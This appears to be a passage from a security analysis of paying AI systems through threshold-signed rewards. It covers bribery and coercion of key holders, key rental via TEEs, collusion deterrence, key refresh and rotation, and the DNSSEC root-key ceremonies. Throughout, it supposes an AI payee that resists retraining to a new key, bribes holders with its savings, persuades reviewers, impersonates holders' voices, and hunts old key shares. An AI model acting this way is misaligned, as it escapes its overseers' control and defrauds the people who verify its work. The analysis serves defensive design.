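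**Practice.** *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people whose own AI agents had been turned against them. It attributed the failures to mistaken ideas about how such systems work rather than to carelessness, and recommended deliberate pauses and practice in simulated attacks. An issuer could slip false claims into the holders' ordinary work and count how many they approve. These tests would give holders practice and replace the assumed percentages in the table with measurements, although holders might do better in a year when they expect tests.

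**Rotating reviewers.** Regularly replacing reviewers stops the payee from building a long relationship with any of them. But new reviewers know less about the work, and in the debating experiment AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4). Rotation also brings in more people who might be easy to persuade. If 5% of candidates are easy to persuade, a fixed panel of three has a 14% chance of including at least one, while nine people serving in turn have a 37% chance. The issuer can replace one reviewer at a time, so that experienced people always remain, and require several approvals, so that one credulous newcomer can't approve a payment alone.

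Developers could also train the payee not to persuade key holders. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agree to argue for things like terrorism, while Gemini 3 Pro usually does. But the four models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) accepted every political persuasion task they were given. Asking for payment is more ordinary than political advocacy, and a developer would not want to forbid it, because an honest system needs to explain what it has done.

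## Bribery, coercion and collusion among key holders

A key holder can know that the AI system hasn't earned a payment and still sign it for money or out of fear. Better displays and independent tests of the work don't prevent this, because the holder isn't mistaken. The cryptography doesn't prevent it either. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* observes that when a service signs for its customers, nothing stops its servers from signing transactions the customer never approved if enough of them collude.

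### When a bribe pays

Suppose each holder would sign false payments for a price b. Bribing t of them is profitable when

t × b < V

where V is the total value of the payments the attacker collects before someone stops them.

Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme guards a fund of $1 million, and each holder would sell for $100,000. Without limits on payments, the attacker spends $300,000 and takes the whole fund. With a cap of $2,000 a day, a three-day delay and discovery after ten days, V is only $14,000, so the bribe is profitable only if the three holders would accept less than about $4,700 each. At $100,000 each, the fraud would have to go unnoticed for more than 153 days to be profitable. Paying another $100,000 to the auditor who reads the payment log would raise that to 203 days, but a corrupt auditor might well keep the fraud hidden that long.

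The bribe needed to corrupt a key holder depends on how much the holder could lose and how likely they are to be caught. *TEE-BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) models cloud companies that could collude to extract a secret from their protected servers. The colluders split the prize equally, but if they are caught, they get nothing and each loses F. If the probability of being caught is p, colluding pays on average when each share exceeds F × p/(1 − p). For a holder who would lose $500,000 in earnings and fines, the share must exceed about $88,000 if p is 15%, and $500,000 if p is 50%.

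Each additional conspirator might expose the plot. If each has a 15% chance of doing so, a group of three is caught 39% of the time and a group of five 56%. If each member again loses $500,000 when caught, the smallest prize that makes collusion worthwhile rises from about $0.9 million for three people to about $3.1 million for five.

The attacker will first approach the holders who would accept the smallest bribes. If a payment needs three of five signatures, and the holders would accept $20,000, $50,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million, the attacker can buy enough signatures for $170,000. The two holders who are hardest to bribe don't raise that total unless each of them can veto a payment during the delay. The attacker must then bribe all five or hope that the others don't notice the payment.

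The harm from a bribe also depends on what the attacker buys, because a signature is good for only one payment while a copied key share keeps working. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that jointly hold a decryption key and might sell access to it. It proves that a penalty deters the sale only if it is at least as large as the total value of all the periods the leak exposes. If each week's data is worth $14,000 to a buyer, the group must stand to lose $728,000 when one key lasts a year, but only $14,000 when each week has its own key. A stolen signing key is easier to detect than a leaked decryption key, since its buyer has to present payments that other people can see. But Lin and colleagues also warn that a device that never releases its key share is not enough, because the holder can hand over the device, and this applies to signing keys too.

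### A payee with its own money

An outside thief has to recover the bribes from the stolen payments, but an AI system that values points doesn't, because no sum of money is worth more to it than the points. It will pay any bribe it can afford, so the condition becomes t × b ≤ M, where t is the number of key holders needed to sign, b is the bribe each requires, and M is all the money the system can spend. A cap expressed in dollars doesn't change this condition.

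An AI system paid in money could save its wages to bribe key holders. At 10 cents a day, the wage in Forethought's main example, it would need about 8,200 years to save $300,000. At $1,000 a day, the wage for a much less risk-averse system, it would need 300 days.

An AI system could also earn money elsewhere. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, mention an agent called Terminal of Truths, which promoted a token in its cryptocurrency wallet until its holding was worth over $1 million. They argue that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that pay out automatically when a condition is met, would make it easier for AI agents to recruit human helpers, for example to bribe politicians. The helper doesn't need to trust the agent or even know that it is an AI, and the offer can remain open after people shut the agent down. This is a position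 paper, and it reports no case of an agent bribing anyone. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that exchanges can identify people who cash out, and that the companies behind some digital currencies can freeze funds.

Suggested safeguards include spending limits and wallets that need a human signature. An issuer could go further and leave the AI system's earnings with a foundation that spends them only on approved purposes. This would make the money hard to use for bribes, but earnings that the system can't spend freely may also be worth less to it.

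### Bribes that neither side has to take on trust

Bribes are normally hard to arrange. If the attacker pays first, the holder can keep the money and refuse to sign, or go to the police. If the holder signs first, the attacker can refuse to pay. Neither can sue the other. When the attacker needs three holders, each of them also has to worry that either of the other two will reveal the scheme.

A smart contract reduces the need for key holders to trust an attacker who offers them a bribe. The attacker deposits the money under a rule that pays it to whoever supplies a valid signature on a particular record. The holders can see that the money is there, and the attacker can't withdraw it. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) similarly argues that people who hold shares of customers' encrypted wills for decades can pool their shares without leaving a trace, and can organise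 and pay for the collusion without trusting one another.

Trusted hardware allows a longer arrangement, in which a holder rents out a key. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a wallet that does this, using a trusted execution environment (TEE):

1. A program inside the TEE generates the key. Nobody sees it, including its official owner.
2. The TEE's attestation shows a buyer which program controls the key and what rules it follows.
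3. The buyer pays, and the program signs only what the buyer has paid for.

In what researchers call key encumbrance, a program restricts how the owner can use a key, so the owner can't cheat the buyer by using it in a forbidden way. The owner can still sign everything else as usual, so the owner's colleagues notice nothing. Austgen and colleagues also describe the sale of access to a multisignature key and a coordinated theft by several owners. A program for such a theft could hold back all the signatures until enough owners had joined, so that nobody had to take the risk of going first.

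*Liquefaction* followed earlier work on buying votes in organisations that make decisions on a blockchain. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) presented a working prototype and released the code, because its authors thought the short-term threat was limited. The technique also has legitimate uses, such as giving someone temporary access to an account, and Oasis' *Privana* advertises a commercial product based on it.

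Criminals who rely on TEEs face the same weaknesses as other users. A holder who kept the server at home could use an attack like TEE.fail to fake the attestation and cheat the buyer, so a careful buyer would insist on a server in a third party's data centre.

### Proving that a key is not for rent

The main proposed defence against key encumbrance is a proof of Complete Knowledge, which shows that the owner has seen the whole key, or could have. This makes renting out the key unworkable, because a buyer can't rely on a program to control a key that the owner may also have on paper.

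To produce the proof, the owner must compute a hash function on a huge number of inputs. The method assumes that a TEE, or a group computing jointly, could hash only a fraction of them in secret. The owner must therefore know the remaining inputs and can work out the key from them. Earlier designs needed so many hashes that old Bitcoin mining machines were suggested for the work. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces the number by making the owner compute the hashes one after another, which could let ordinary computers produce the proof. A version that needs a lot of memory gives better protection against TEEs.

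For signed payments, this defence conflicts with the advice to keep keys in an HSM, because an honest holder whose HSM never reveals the share would fail the test. The issuer would have to choose between shares that holders can't copy and shares that they can't credibly rent out. An HSM that the issuer sets up itself is probably the better choice, because it also stops the holder from moving the share into a TEE. Neither method stops a holder from selling a single signature, because the buyer needs only a valid result.

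### Rewards for informers

Holders could also put down a deposit that they lose if they collude, as *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed for groups that guard encrypted messages. *Breaking Omertà* (Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) adds a reward for any colluder who proves that the collusion happened. Each holder deposits slightly more than the expected gain per colluder plus a margin. If only one person informs, the reward is larger than anyone's gain from the plot. If two or more inform, everybody loses their deposit and nobody gets a reward, which stops the colluders from all informing and sharing the money.

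The colluders can respond with a smart contract that holds a second deposit from each of them and destroys it if anyone informs. Kelkar and colleagues prove that a large enough second deposit defeats any reward scheme, even if informers are anonymous. Their own scheme withstands second deposits of up to (t − 1) × m, where t is the number of people who must collude and m is the margin. With a margin of $1,000, each colluder would have to deposit almost $1 million if 1,000 people must collude, but only $2,000 in a 3-of-5 scheme, so the method does little to deter collusion among a small group of key holders.

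The informer also needs proof. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that a company storing customers' cryptocurrency split its key so that nobody can use it without at least one key holder learning the whole key. Knowing the whole key then proves the collusion. But honest signing would also expose the key to a holder, which threshold signing is meant to prevent. The method is therefore better suited to savings that rarely move than to weekly payments.

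### Finding out who signed

The risk of being caught raises the bribe a holder will demand only if somebody can work out who signed. Multisignatures reveal who signed, but plain threshold signatures don't. The coordinator of a threshold signature can keep each holder's response as evidence, but corrupt holders can run their own coordinator and keep no records. In 2022 Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo described a threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but lets someone with a secret tracing key identify them.

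Traceable secret sharing, which Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan introduced in 2021, is a way to identify holders who sell their shares. Sellers might hide their shares inside a program that recovers the secret once the buyer supplies the missing ones. An investigator who obtains this program can test it with chosen inputs and identify at least one seller from its outputs. The original design covers stored secrets, such as key backups, but not joint signing.

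| Method | What the evidence proves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold signature | Somebody used the signing key on this record | Anyone |
| Multisignature | These particular keys signed this record | Anyone |
| Threshold signature with tracing | These holders' shares produced this signature | Whoever has the tracing key |
| Traceable secret sharing | This holder's share is inside the program | An investigator who obtains the program, and then a court |

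Kelkar and colleagues point out that most accountability methods need someone to run the tracing, and colluders could bribe that person too. Traceable sharing also does nothing until an investigator obtains the program.

None of this evidence shows motive. A signature looks the same whether the holder was bribed, deceived or threatened, and a stolen share looks the same as one the holder sold. An issuer that automatically confiscated deposits would therefore punish victims along with criminals. It would do better to use the evidence to decide whom to investigate.

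### The bribed staff at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed customer support staff outside the United States to copy customer records. The records covered 69,461 people and included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The criminals used them to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into sending cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest. It estimated that the breach would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

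The bribes were tiny compared with the damage. According to a lawsuit against the contractor that employed some of the staff, one worker photographed customer records for $200 each. The size of a bribe depends on what the insider earns and fears, so it can be far smaller than the damage it causes.

The support staff had no access to passwords or private keys. Key holders would be fewer, better paid and more aware of the stakes, so $200 is a poor guide to what it would cost to bribe them. It is a better guide to the cost of bribing the people around them, such as the assistant who schedules the signing sessions or the technician who services the safe. An attacker might first pay these people for the holders' addresses and details of their habits.

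### Violence and threats

Leaked addresses and balances also help violent criminals. The security company CertiK counted 72 confirmed physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders in 2025, about 75% more than in 2024, with confirmed losses of about $41 million. France had 19, the most of any country. The true numbers are probably higher, because some victims don't go to the police.

In January 2025, kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the hardware wallet company Ledger, and his partner. They cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another co-founder. Police freed both captives.

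Many victims of such attacks can transfer their whole fortune alone within minutes. A key holder in a 3-of-5 scheme can't, so the attackers would need two more signatures. But the Balland case shows why kidnapping one holder might be enough. The attackers can send their demand to the other holders, who may sign to save the captive's life even if they all use separate devices and work for different employers.

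A payment limit that the key holders can't lift protects them from coercion better than relying on their courage to resist. If a foundation waits three days before paying and never pays more than $2,000 a day, even holders who want to give in can't quickly pay a large ransom. The issuer should publish these limits, because they only deter kidnappers who know about them.

A holder under threat could enter a duress PIN, a second PIN that makes the device seem to work normally while it warns the other holders. The device should still produce a valid signature, because anyone can check a signature in seconds and a faulty one would alert the attackers. The other holders can then stop the payment during the delay before it takes effect. If an AI system accepts points immediately, they have no time to do this. Attackers who have read about duress PINs may also demand both numbers, and holders will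 sometimes enter the wrong one.

Key holders in different countries are harder for one gang to reach or one government to compel. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the limit of two holders per group also applies to countries. Distance slows signing and makes it harder for holders to meet in person. It also gives little protection against a payee that can send bribes and threats anywhere.

Criminals can't easily threaten or bribe key holders whose names they don't know. But if the names are secret, the public can't check whether the holders are independent, and may not learn who approved a corrupt payment. An issuer could name the institutions that hold shares, give each key a number and reveal the people's names only to an outside auditor. The public could then see from a multisignature that, for example, keys 2, 4 and 5 had approved a payment, and the auditor could find out who was responsible. This might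 hide the holders from street criminals, but it would be less effective against an AI system that works with the issuer's staff and can see who goes into the signing room.

### Holders who use the AI system for themselves

Key holders may collude without an outside bribe, because the power to pay an AI system is valuable in itself. If a system works for signed payments, three corrupt holders in a 3-of-5 scheme can offer it 50 units to break into a rival's computers or find compromising material about a politician. They don't have to deceive or coerce the system, because the payment passes every check. The system may also have no reason to report holders who pay it well.

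The same three holders can also threaten to stop all payments. They could demand money from the issuer, or demand favours from the AI system before they approve rewards it has already earned.

Bribery, coercion and collusion become more dangerous as payment more reliably secures the AI system's cooperation, because a stolen or misused key then gives more control over the system. Raising the threshold to 4-of-5 would make corrupt payments harder, but two holders could then block legitimate ones.

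Corrupt key holders who paid the system to break into a rival's computers would log a false reason, such as "security audit", to avoid exposure. An auditor could ask for the work behind the entry and compare it with the hash in the record. The holders could prepare an innocent report in advance, but they would need one for each payment. The issuer can also separate the people who sign payments from those who give the system its tasks and control its access to computers. Corrupt holders could then promise a reward but would need accomplices to get the work done. Payment should never be the system's only reason to accept or refuse a task. A developer can limit what the holders can buy by training the system to refuse to hack rivals, whatever the reward.

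### One company or several institutions

The issuer can give all the shares to employees of one company or divide them among, for instance, a developer, a university, a charity, an audit firm and a government laboratory.

| | One company | Several institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from above | One executive can put pressure on every holder | No manager is in charge of them all |
| Court orders | One court may be able to reach every share | Courts in several countries may have to act |
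| Bankruptcy | Can end all payments | The others can carry on if enough remain |
| Signing sessions | Easy to arrange | Slower, with more people to coordinate |
| Blame for a bad payment | Clear | Each institution can point to the others |

Separate institutions can still collude. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026), which is about releasing sensitive statements once enough people have signed them, recommends choosing trustees from institutions with different interests and fixing their legal duties and penalties in advance. Five AI developers would be a poor choice of key holders, because they might all want to keep payments low or hide what their systems can do.

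The losses a large institution would suffer if caught colluding may not deter its employees. Shamis and colleagues, of the blockchain company Subzero Labs, estimate that five big cloud providers, any three of which could collude, could safely protect about $1.2 trillion. They assume that a company would lose $135 billion in market value if caught, that the chance of detection is 15%, based on research into price-fixing cartels, and that colluders could extract only 6% of the total before somebody stopped them. But shareholders would bear most of the $135 billion. An employee who can use the company's key share alone compares the bribe with their own salary and the risk of prison, as the bribed support staff presumably did.

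Each institution should therefore require several of its own people to use its share. If each of five institutions requires two out of three employees, and three institutions must sign, an attacker has to corrupt six people instead of three. If each person has an independent 5% chance of being corrupted, the attacker's chance of being able to sign falls from 0.12% to about 0.0004%. If each person instead has an independent 5% chance of being absent, the issuer's chance of being unable to sign falls by the same amount. This arrangement requires fifteen holders, all of whom need training, protection and eventually successors.

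Even this arrangement doesn't fully constrain the developer. A company that can retrain the AI system might make it accept a different verification key and then issue payments without the other institutions. To prevent that, those institutions would need some control over changes to the system, or at least a reliable way to check which key it accepts.

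## Replacing shares, key holders and keys

Key holders can retire, fall out with the issuer, lose their devices or die, and any of them may have leaked a share without knowing it. The issuer can respond by giving the same holders new shares of the same key (share refresh), giving new shares of that key to different holders (resharing), or replacing the signing key and its verification key with a new pair (key rotation).

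### Share refresh

Amir Herzberg, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Moti Yung introduced share refresh in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995). The shares are points on a polynomial whose value at zero is the key. To refresh them, the holders add a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero, which changes every share but not the key.

In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the key is 7, the line is 7 + 3x modulo 17, and the shares are 10, 13 and 16. Adding the line 5x gives 7 + 8x, so the new shares are 15, 6 and 14. Holders 1 and 3 now get 10 × 15 + 8 × 14 = 262, which is still 7 modulo 17. The verification key is still 72, so the change doesn't affect verifiers.

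A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 10, and later steals holder 3's new share, 14, gets 10 × 10 + 8 × 14 = 212, which leaves a remainder of 8, the wrong key. An old share and a new one fit every possible key equally well, because the old and new lines differ by a random amount.

Anyone who knew the number 5 could convert old shares into new ones, so the holders choose it together:

1. Each holder picks a random multiple of x. Holder 1 picks 2x, holder 2 picks 9x and holder 3 picks 11x, which add up to 22x, or 5x.
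2. Each holder publishes g raised to their multiplier and privately sends every other holder one point on their line. Holder 2 publishes 8^9 = 76 and sends holder 3 the number 27, or 10.
3. The recipients check the points. Holder 3 finds that 8^10 and 76^3 both leave a remainder of 93. The published number can only describe a line through zero, so a dishonest holder can't change the key.
4. Each holder adds the points to their old share, then deletes the old share and the points.

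After a refresh, an attacker with fewer than t shares has to start again. Refreshing does nothing against an attacker who already has t shares, and therefore the key. It takes an extra session with several exchanges of messages, which is tedious with offline computers. A holder who misses the session is left with a useless share.

Herzberg and colleagues also showed how to replace a missing share. Suppose holder 2 loses the new share, 6. Holders 1 and 3 jointly pick a random line that is zero at x = 2, such as 3(x − 2), add its values at x = 1 and x = 3 to their own shares, and send holder 2 the results, 12 and 0. The line through (1, 12) and (3, 0) equals 6, the missing share, at x = 2. At x = 0 it equals 1 instead of the key, so holder 2 doesn't learn the key.

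### Resharing to new holders

In 1997, Yvo Desmedt and Sushil Jajodia described a way to move a secret to a new group. At least t of the old holders each treat their weighted share as a secret and split it among the newcomers, and each newcomer adds up the pieces they receive. After the refresh above, the weighted shares of holders 1 and 3 are 14 and 10. If they pick the lines 14 + 6x and 10 + 5x, three newcomers' pieces add up to points on the line 7 + 11x, so their shares are 1, 12 and 6. With polynomials of a higher degree, the same two holders could pass the key to a 5-of-9 group.

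The old shares remain dangerous because the key is the same. The original shares 10 and 16, for example, still combine to give 7. If t people who held shares in the same period kept copies, they can sign payments for as long as anyone accepts the verification key, even years after they all left. In a 3-of-5 scheme, at least three holders must therefore delete their old shares, but nobody can prove that they have deleted a number. The best available substitute for proof is to keep the shares in devices that never release them and destroy those devices in front of witnesses. Former holders may also be cheaper to bribe, since they have no salary to lose and no colleagues watching them.

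Giving each newcomer another point on the old polynomial would be easier, but once the issuer had replaced all five holders this way, ten people would have usable shares. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three of the ten are compromised is 1.15%, about ten times as high as with five people.

The issuer might also require four of the five holders to approve a new holder. Cryptography can't enforce this, because any three holders have enough shares to pass the key to anyone. Changing the holders also doesn't expel an intruder, as Drift's change of council showed.

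### Key rotation

If an attacker may have t shares, the issuer needs a new key.

| Operation | Signing key | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share refresh | Same | Up to t − 1 stolen shares | A key that someone has already stolen |
| Resharing | Same | Departures, or an unsuitable threshold | Old shares that t former holders kept |
| Key rotation | New | Theft of the whole key | Verifiers that still accept the old key |

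Although generating a new key takes an afternoon, getting every verifier to accept it and reject the old one can take years, as the operators of the DNS root signing key have found.

### Who holds the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds signatures to stop anyone from substituting a false address. The signatures form a chain that starts from one key, the root key signing key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation, manages this key through an affiliate, PTI, which performs the IANA functions.

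According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, 21 unpaid volunteers help guard the key. None may come from ICANN, PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites in the United States. The other seven hold shares needed to restore a backup. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists their names and countries, which include Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Zimbabwe.

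IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the HSM. This isn't threshold signing, because the HSM contains the whole key. The officers' smart cards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes. The cards are protected physically, in safe deposit boxes at the site. Each officer takes home only a metal key to one box, so a bribed officer would have no card to hand over.

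Ceremonies usually take place four times a year, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*. A typical one runs as follows:

1. Staff open the safes. In the 2022 edition of IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure*, the employee who leads the ceremony may not enter the ceremony room or the safe room without an internal witness, and other employees hold the combinations.
2. At least three officers unlock their boxes and put their cards into the HSM one at a time.
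3. The participants compare a hash of the signing request with the hash they expect.
4. The HSM signs the short-term keys that will sign the root zone for the next three months. The officers must stay for as long as it is active.
5. Staff shut down the HSM and seal the equipment in numbered bags that show tampering.

The root key therefore works like the offline key that signs a weekly permission for a networked key. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) links to a recording of the live broadcast and to separate audit footage. It also shows that the operator kept the following day free in case of problems.

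If each officer independently had a 5% chance of being absent, fewer than three of the seven would be available about once in 166,000 ceremonies. But the pandemic kept officers from travelling during the same period, so their absences were not independent. At each of its ceremonies in April 2020 and February 2021, the operator signed enough short-term keys to last nine months. The policy allows this in emergencies but requires the operator to keep the later signatures locked away until they are due.

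IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) has staff film themselves drilling open the deposit boxes if the officers can't attend and time is running out. The 3-of-7 rule therefore makes misuse of the key visible but not physically impossible. If the key is stolen, or lost along with its backups, the operator generates a new one and publishes it. This recovery works because the people who run DNS servers recognise ICANN's authority and can install the new key by hand.

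### Two changes of the root key

A resolver is a server that looks up addresses for users. Slides from a presentation to DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, describe how resolvers learn about a new root key. The operator publishes the new key in a list signed with the current key, starts signing with the new key after a waiting period, and later marks the old key as revoked and removes it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that resolvers watch a new key for at least 30 days before they trust it, so someone who published a false key would have to control the infrastructure for over a month.

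ICANN planned the first root key change, or rollover, for October 2017. A few months earlier, some resolvers had begun to report which root keys they trusted. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes the reports as confusing. Some listed keys that had never been used for the root, and others listed only the old key. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact operators and software developers who had not added the new key. The rollover took place on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption.

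The operators had meant to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies. They generated a new key in April 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to stop supporting the HSMs that held it. They bought HSMs from another company and generated the current key in April 2024. The published list has included this key since January 2025.

The new key took over on 11 October 2026. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, but it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes a few cases from user forums. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers with older software. Another user's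 router firmware had only the old key, so name lookups failed whenever checking was on.

ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and start deleting it in April. This planned rotation will then have taken three years, from creating the new key to deleting the old one. An issuer whose only verifier is one foundation could rotate its key in a day, but an issuer whose payees check signatures themselves is closer to ICANN's position. Some of those payees might be like the router.

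### Who may revoke a key

In DNSSEC, a key's revocation must be signed with that same key. This stops outsiders from revoking it, and a thief who revoked it would only make the stolen key useless. But an issuer that has lost its shares can't revoke its key this way. A thief could also use the stolen key to name a false successor while the issuer names the real one, and a verifier who knew only the old key couldn't tell which was real.

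An issuer can make its next key pair in advance, which some digital identity systems call pre-rotation. It publishes a hash of the next verification key along with the current verification key, and locks the next signing key away unused. Verifiers accept a new key only if it matches the hash, so a thief who steals the current signing key can't choose its replacement.

The issuer could also create a separate revocation key that can stop payments but not make them. Using it should require fewer holders than making a payment does, since delay helps a thief. But if any two of five holders can revoke, two corrupt holders can stop all payments.

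An attacker who controls the verifier's network connection can also block the announcement that a key has been revoked, so the verifier goes on accepting the old key. To prevent this, the issuer can publish a signed statement each day confirming that the key is still valid, and the verifier can refuse payments unless it has a recent one. An attacker who blocks the statements then stops payments instead of keeping the stolen key in use. The issuer needs to sign the statements with a separate key, because otherwise whoever stole the payment key could sign them too.

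### Backdated payments

A thief can still sign a payment with a stolen key after the key is revoked, and date the payment to the month before the theft. The signature will be valid, and the date is no evidence of when the payment was signed, because the thief wrote it. If the verifier rejects everything signed with the old key, honest payees lose rewards they have earned, but accepting anything with an early date would let the thief keep issuing backdated payments.

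The verifier needs a date that doesn't depend on the signing key. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a timestamping service that chains the hashes of documents together, as the public payment log does with payments. In 1995, their company, Surety, began printing a summary hash in the *New York Times* every week, so a forger would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

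The public payment log can serve the same purpose if independent organisations keep dated copies of its latest hash. The verifier accepts a payment signed with a revoked key only if the payment entered the log before a cut-off date. Suppose a thief copies the key on 3 March, the issuer notices on 20 March, and the log lists 40 payments from the days between. The issuer sets the cut-off at 3 March, checks the 40 entries against its own decisions and re-signs the genuine ones with the new key.

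This gives a dishonest issuer a way to escape its debts. It could claim that the key was stolen in January and refuse to re-sign payments made after that. An outside auditor should therefore set the cut-off, and the rules could limit how far back the cut-off can go, perhaps to 30 days. But if the thief had the key for longer, as the hackers who stole Microsoft's key may have, forged payments from before the cut-off would still be accepted.

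### Recovery and its side effects

*Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviews 77 published systems for recovering keys or the control they give. Of these, 38 restore the same secret, 16 move control to a new key, and 16 combine the two. The rest are forensic tools or general frameworks.

The reviewers found that recovery shifts trust instead of removing the need for it. Splitting a backup among several servers means trusting them not to collude. Storing it in special hardware means trusting the manufacturer, and letting friends unlock it means trusting the friends. Making recovery easier for the owner also tends to make it easier to abuse, because an attacker can bribe, threaten or deceive each extra helper. Collusion came up as a possible attack on 22 of the systems and coercion on only 8, which the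 reviewers consider an undercount.

A payee could exploit the replacement process without stealing a share, by imitating a key holder's voice, reporting a lost device and asking the others to rebuild the share on a new one. The other holders should insist on meeting the person before rebuilding the share, and refresh all the shares immediately afterwards in case someone has stolen the missing device. Few published designs do anything similar. In 46 of the 77 systems, the owner ends up with the same secret or an equivalent one, and only two finish by refreshing the shares or the group of holders.

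There is little evidence about how people cope with recovery, since only three of the studies tested users. In one, 18 people each gave physical shares to five friends and relatives and later had to collect three of the five. Collecting them was practical but could take days or weeks to arrange.

Safe, the wallet software that Bybit used, lets a chosen person propose new owners, then delays the change so that the present owners can cancel it. An issuer could give this role to a recovery committee. Holders who had lost their shares would let the committee's proposal go through, but three corrupt holders would cancel every attempt to replace them, so the committee would need another way to overrule them.

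### An AI system that accepts one fixed key

All these repairs depend on verifiers accepting a new key when the issuer tells them to. A foundation that redeems vouchers will accept it if it believes the issuer. With points, whether the AI system accepts the new key depends on what the system learned to value.

If an AI system values only signatures under one verification key, new payments are worth nothing to it once the issuer retires that key, and the threat to withhold them no longer deters it. The developer could retrain the system to value signatures under the new key, but the system would have reason to resist, because it would then stop pursuing the points it wants now.

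Revoking the old key also fails, because a thief who has it can go on rewarding the system, and the system gains nothing by heeding an announcement that these payments no longer count. If the system stole the key itself, it would have even less reason to listen. Old shares also remain just as useful to the system for as long as it runs. When the issuer stops paying, the system would no longer risk its regular payments by looking for former holders who kept their shares, so it could start to do so.

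Share refresh and resharing still work, because they leave the verification key unchanged. The issuer must then never lose t shares in the same period. With a 3-of-5 scheme, yearly refreshes and a 5% yearly risk per holder, the chance of such a loss over 20 years is 2.3%. If there is also a 1% chance each year of a fault that exposes every holder, the chance rises to about 20%. Nothing could repair the damage from such a loss or from a break in the signature algorithm.

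### An AI system that accepts the legitimate issuer's key

An AI system could instead value payments signed with whatever key the legitimate issuer currently uses. Key rotation and revocation would then work, and a thief would gain little once the system believed the key was stolen.

But the system now needs a way to decide who the legitimate issuer is, and attackers can target that method. If the system accepts any successor signed with the old key, someone who steals that key can appoint one. If it trusts an official website, a hacker can change the website. Accepting a court's decision is harder to exploit, but a court takes months and may know nothing about the scheme. IETF's *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025), which covers distributing the DNSSEC root key, notes that the decision to trust such a key comes from outside the system that relies on it. People make that decision in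 DNSSEC, but an AI system that judged legitimacy for itself would be choosing who can issue its payments.

The humans may not agree either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal authority to do so, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board was being replaced. In such a dispute, a payee would have a motive to help whichever side promised to pay it more. It could help by persuading people, without breaking any cryptography, and might sincerely conclude that that side was the legitimate one.

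Training a system to respond to "the legitimate issuer" is also harder than training it to respond to a verification key, because the key is one exact number and people disagree about what "the legitimate issuer" means. Developers can't yet be confident of instilling either response, but a program can at least test whether a system responds to the right number.

For money, accepting the issuer's current key is clearly better. A foundation's directors decide which key is valid, courts can review their decision, and the AI system only needs to value the money. For points, a compromise seems safer than either extreme. The system would value signatures from any key that one fixed root key had approved for a limited time, much as the DNS root key approves short-term keys. The issuer could then replace a stolen payment key within weeks. It would use the root key only a few times a year, in ceremonies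 like ICANN's, so a thief would have far fewer chances to steal it. But the issuer could never replace the root key, and the approvals would expire only if the system cared about the date and couldn't change its clock.

### Promises that outlast the people who made them

Only four of the 21 people who became officers and recovery holders for the root key in 2010 still held their posts in 2026. An issuer that promises a payment in 20 years should expect nearly all its key holders to have changed by then. The new holders may think the promise foolish, or the developer may have a new owner who wants the AI system to do other work.

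Under either kind of acceptance, whoever controls the valid key has the same influence as the first holders. With one fixed key, any t holders can transfer it to a buyer without the system detecting the change. A lawful new owner gains the same influence openly under institution-based acceptance. The system might also reject an owner whose aims differ from those of the people who made the promise. That could protect the original bargain, but it could also put the system beyond the control of the people now responsible for it.

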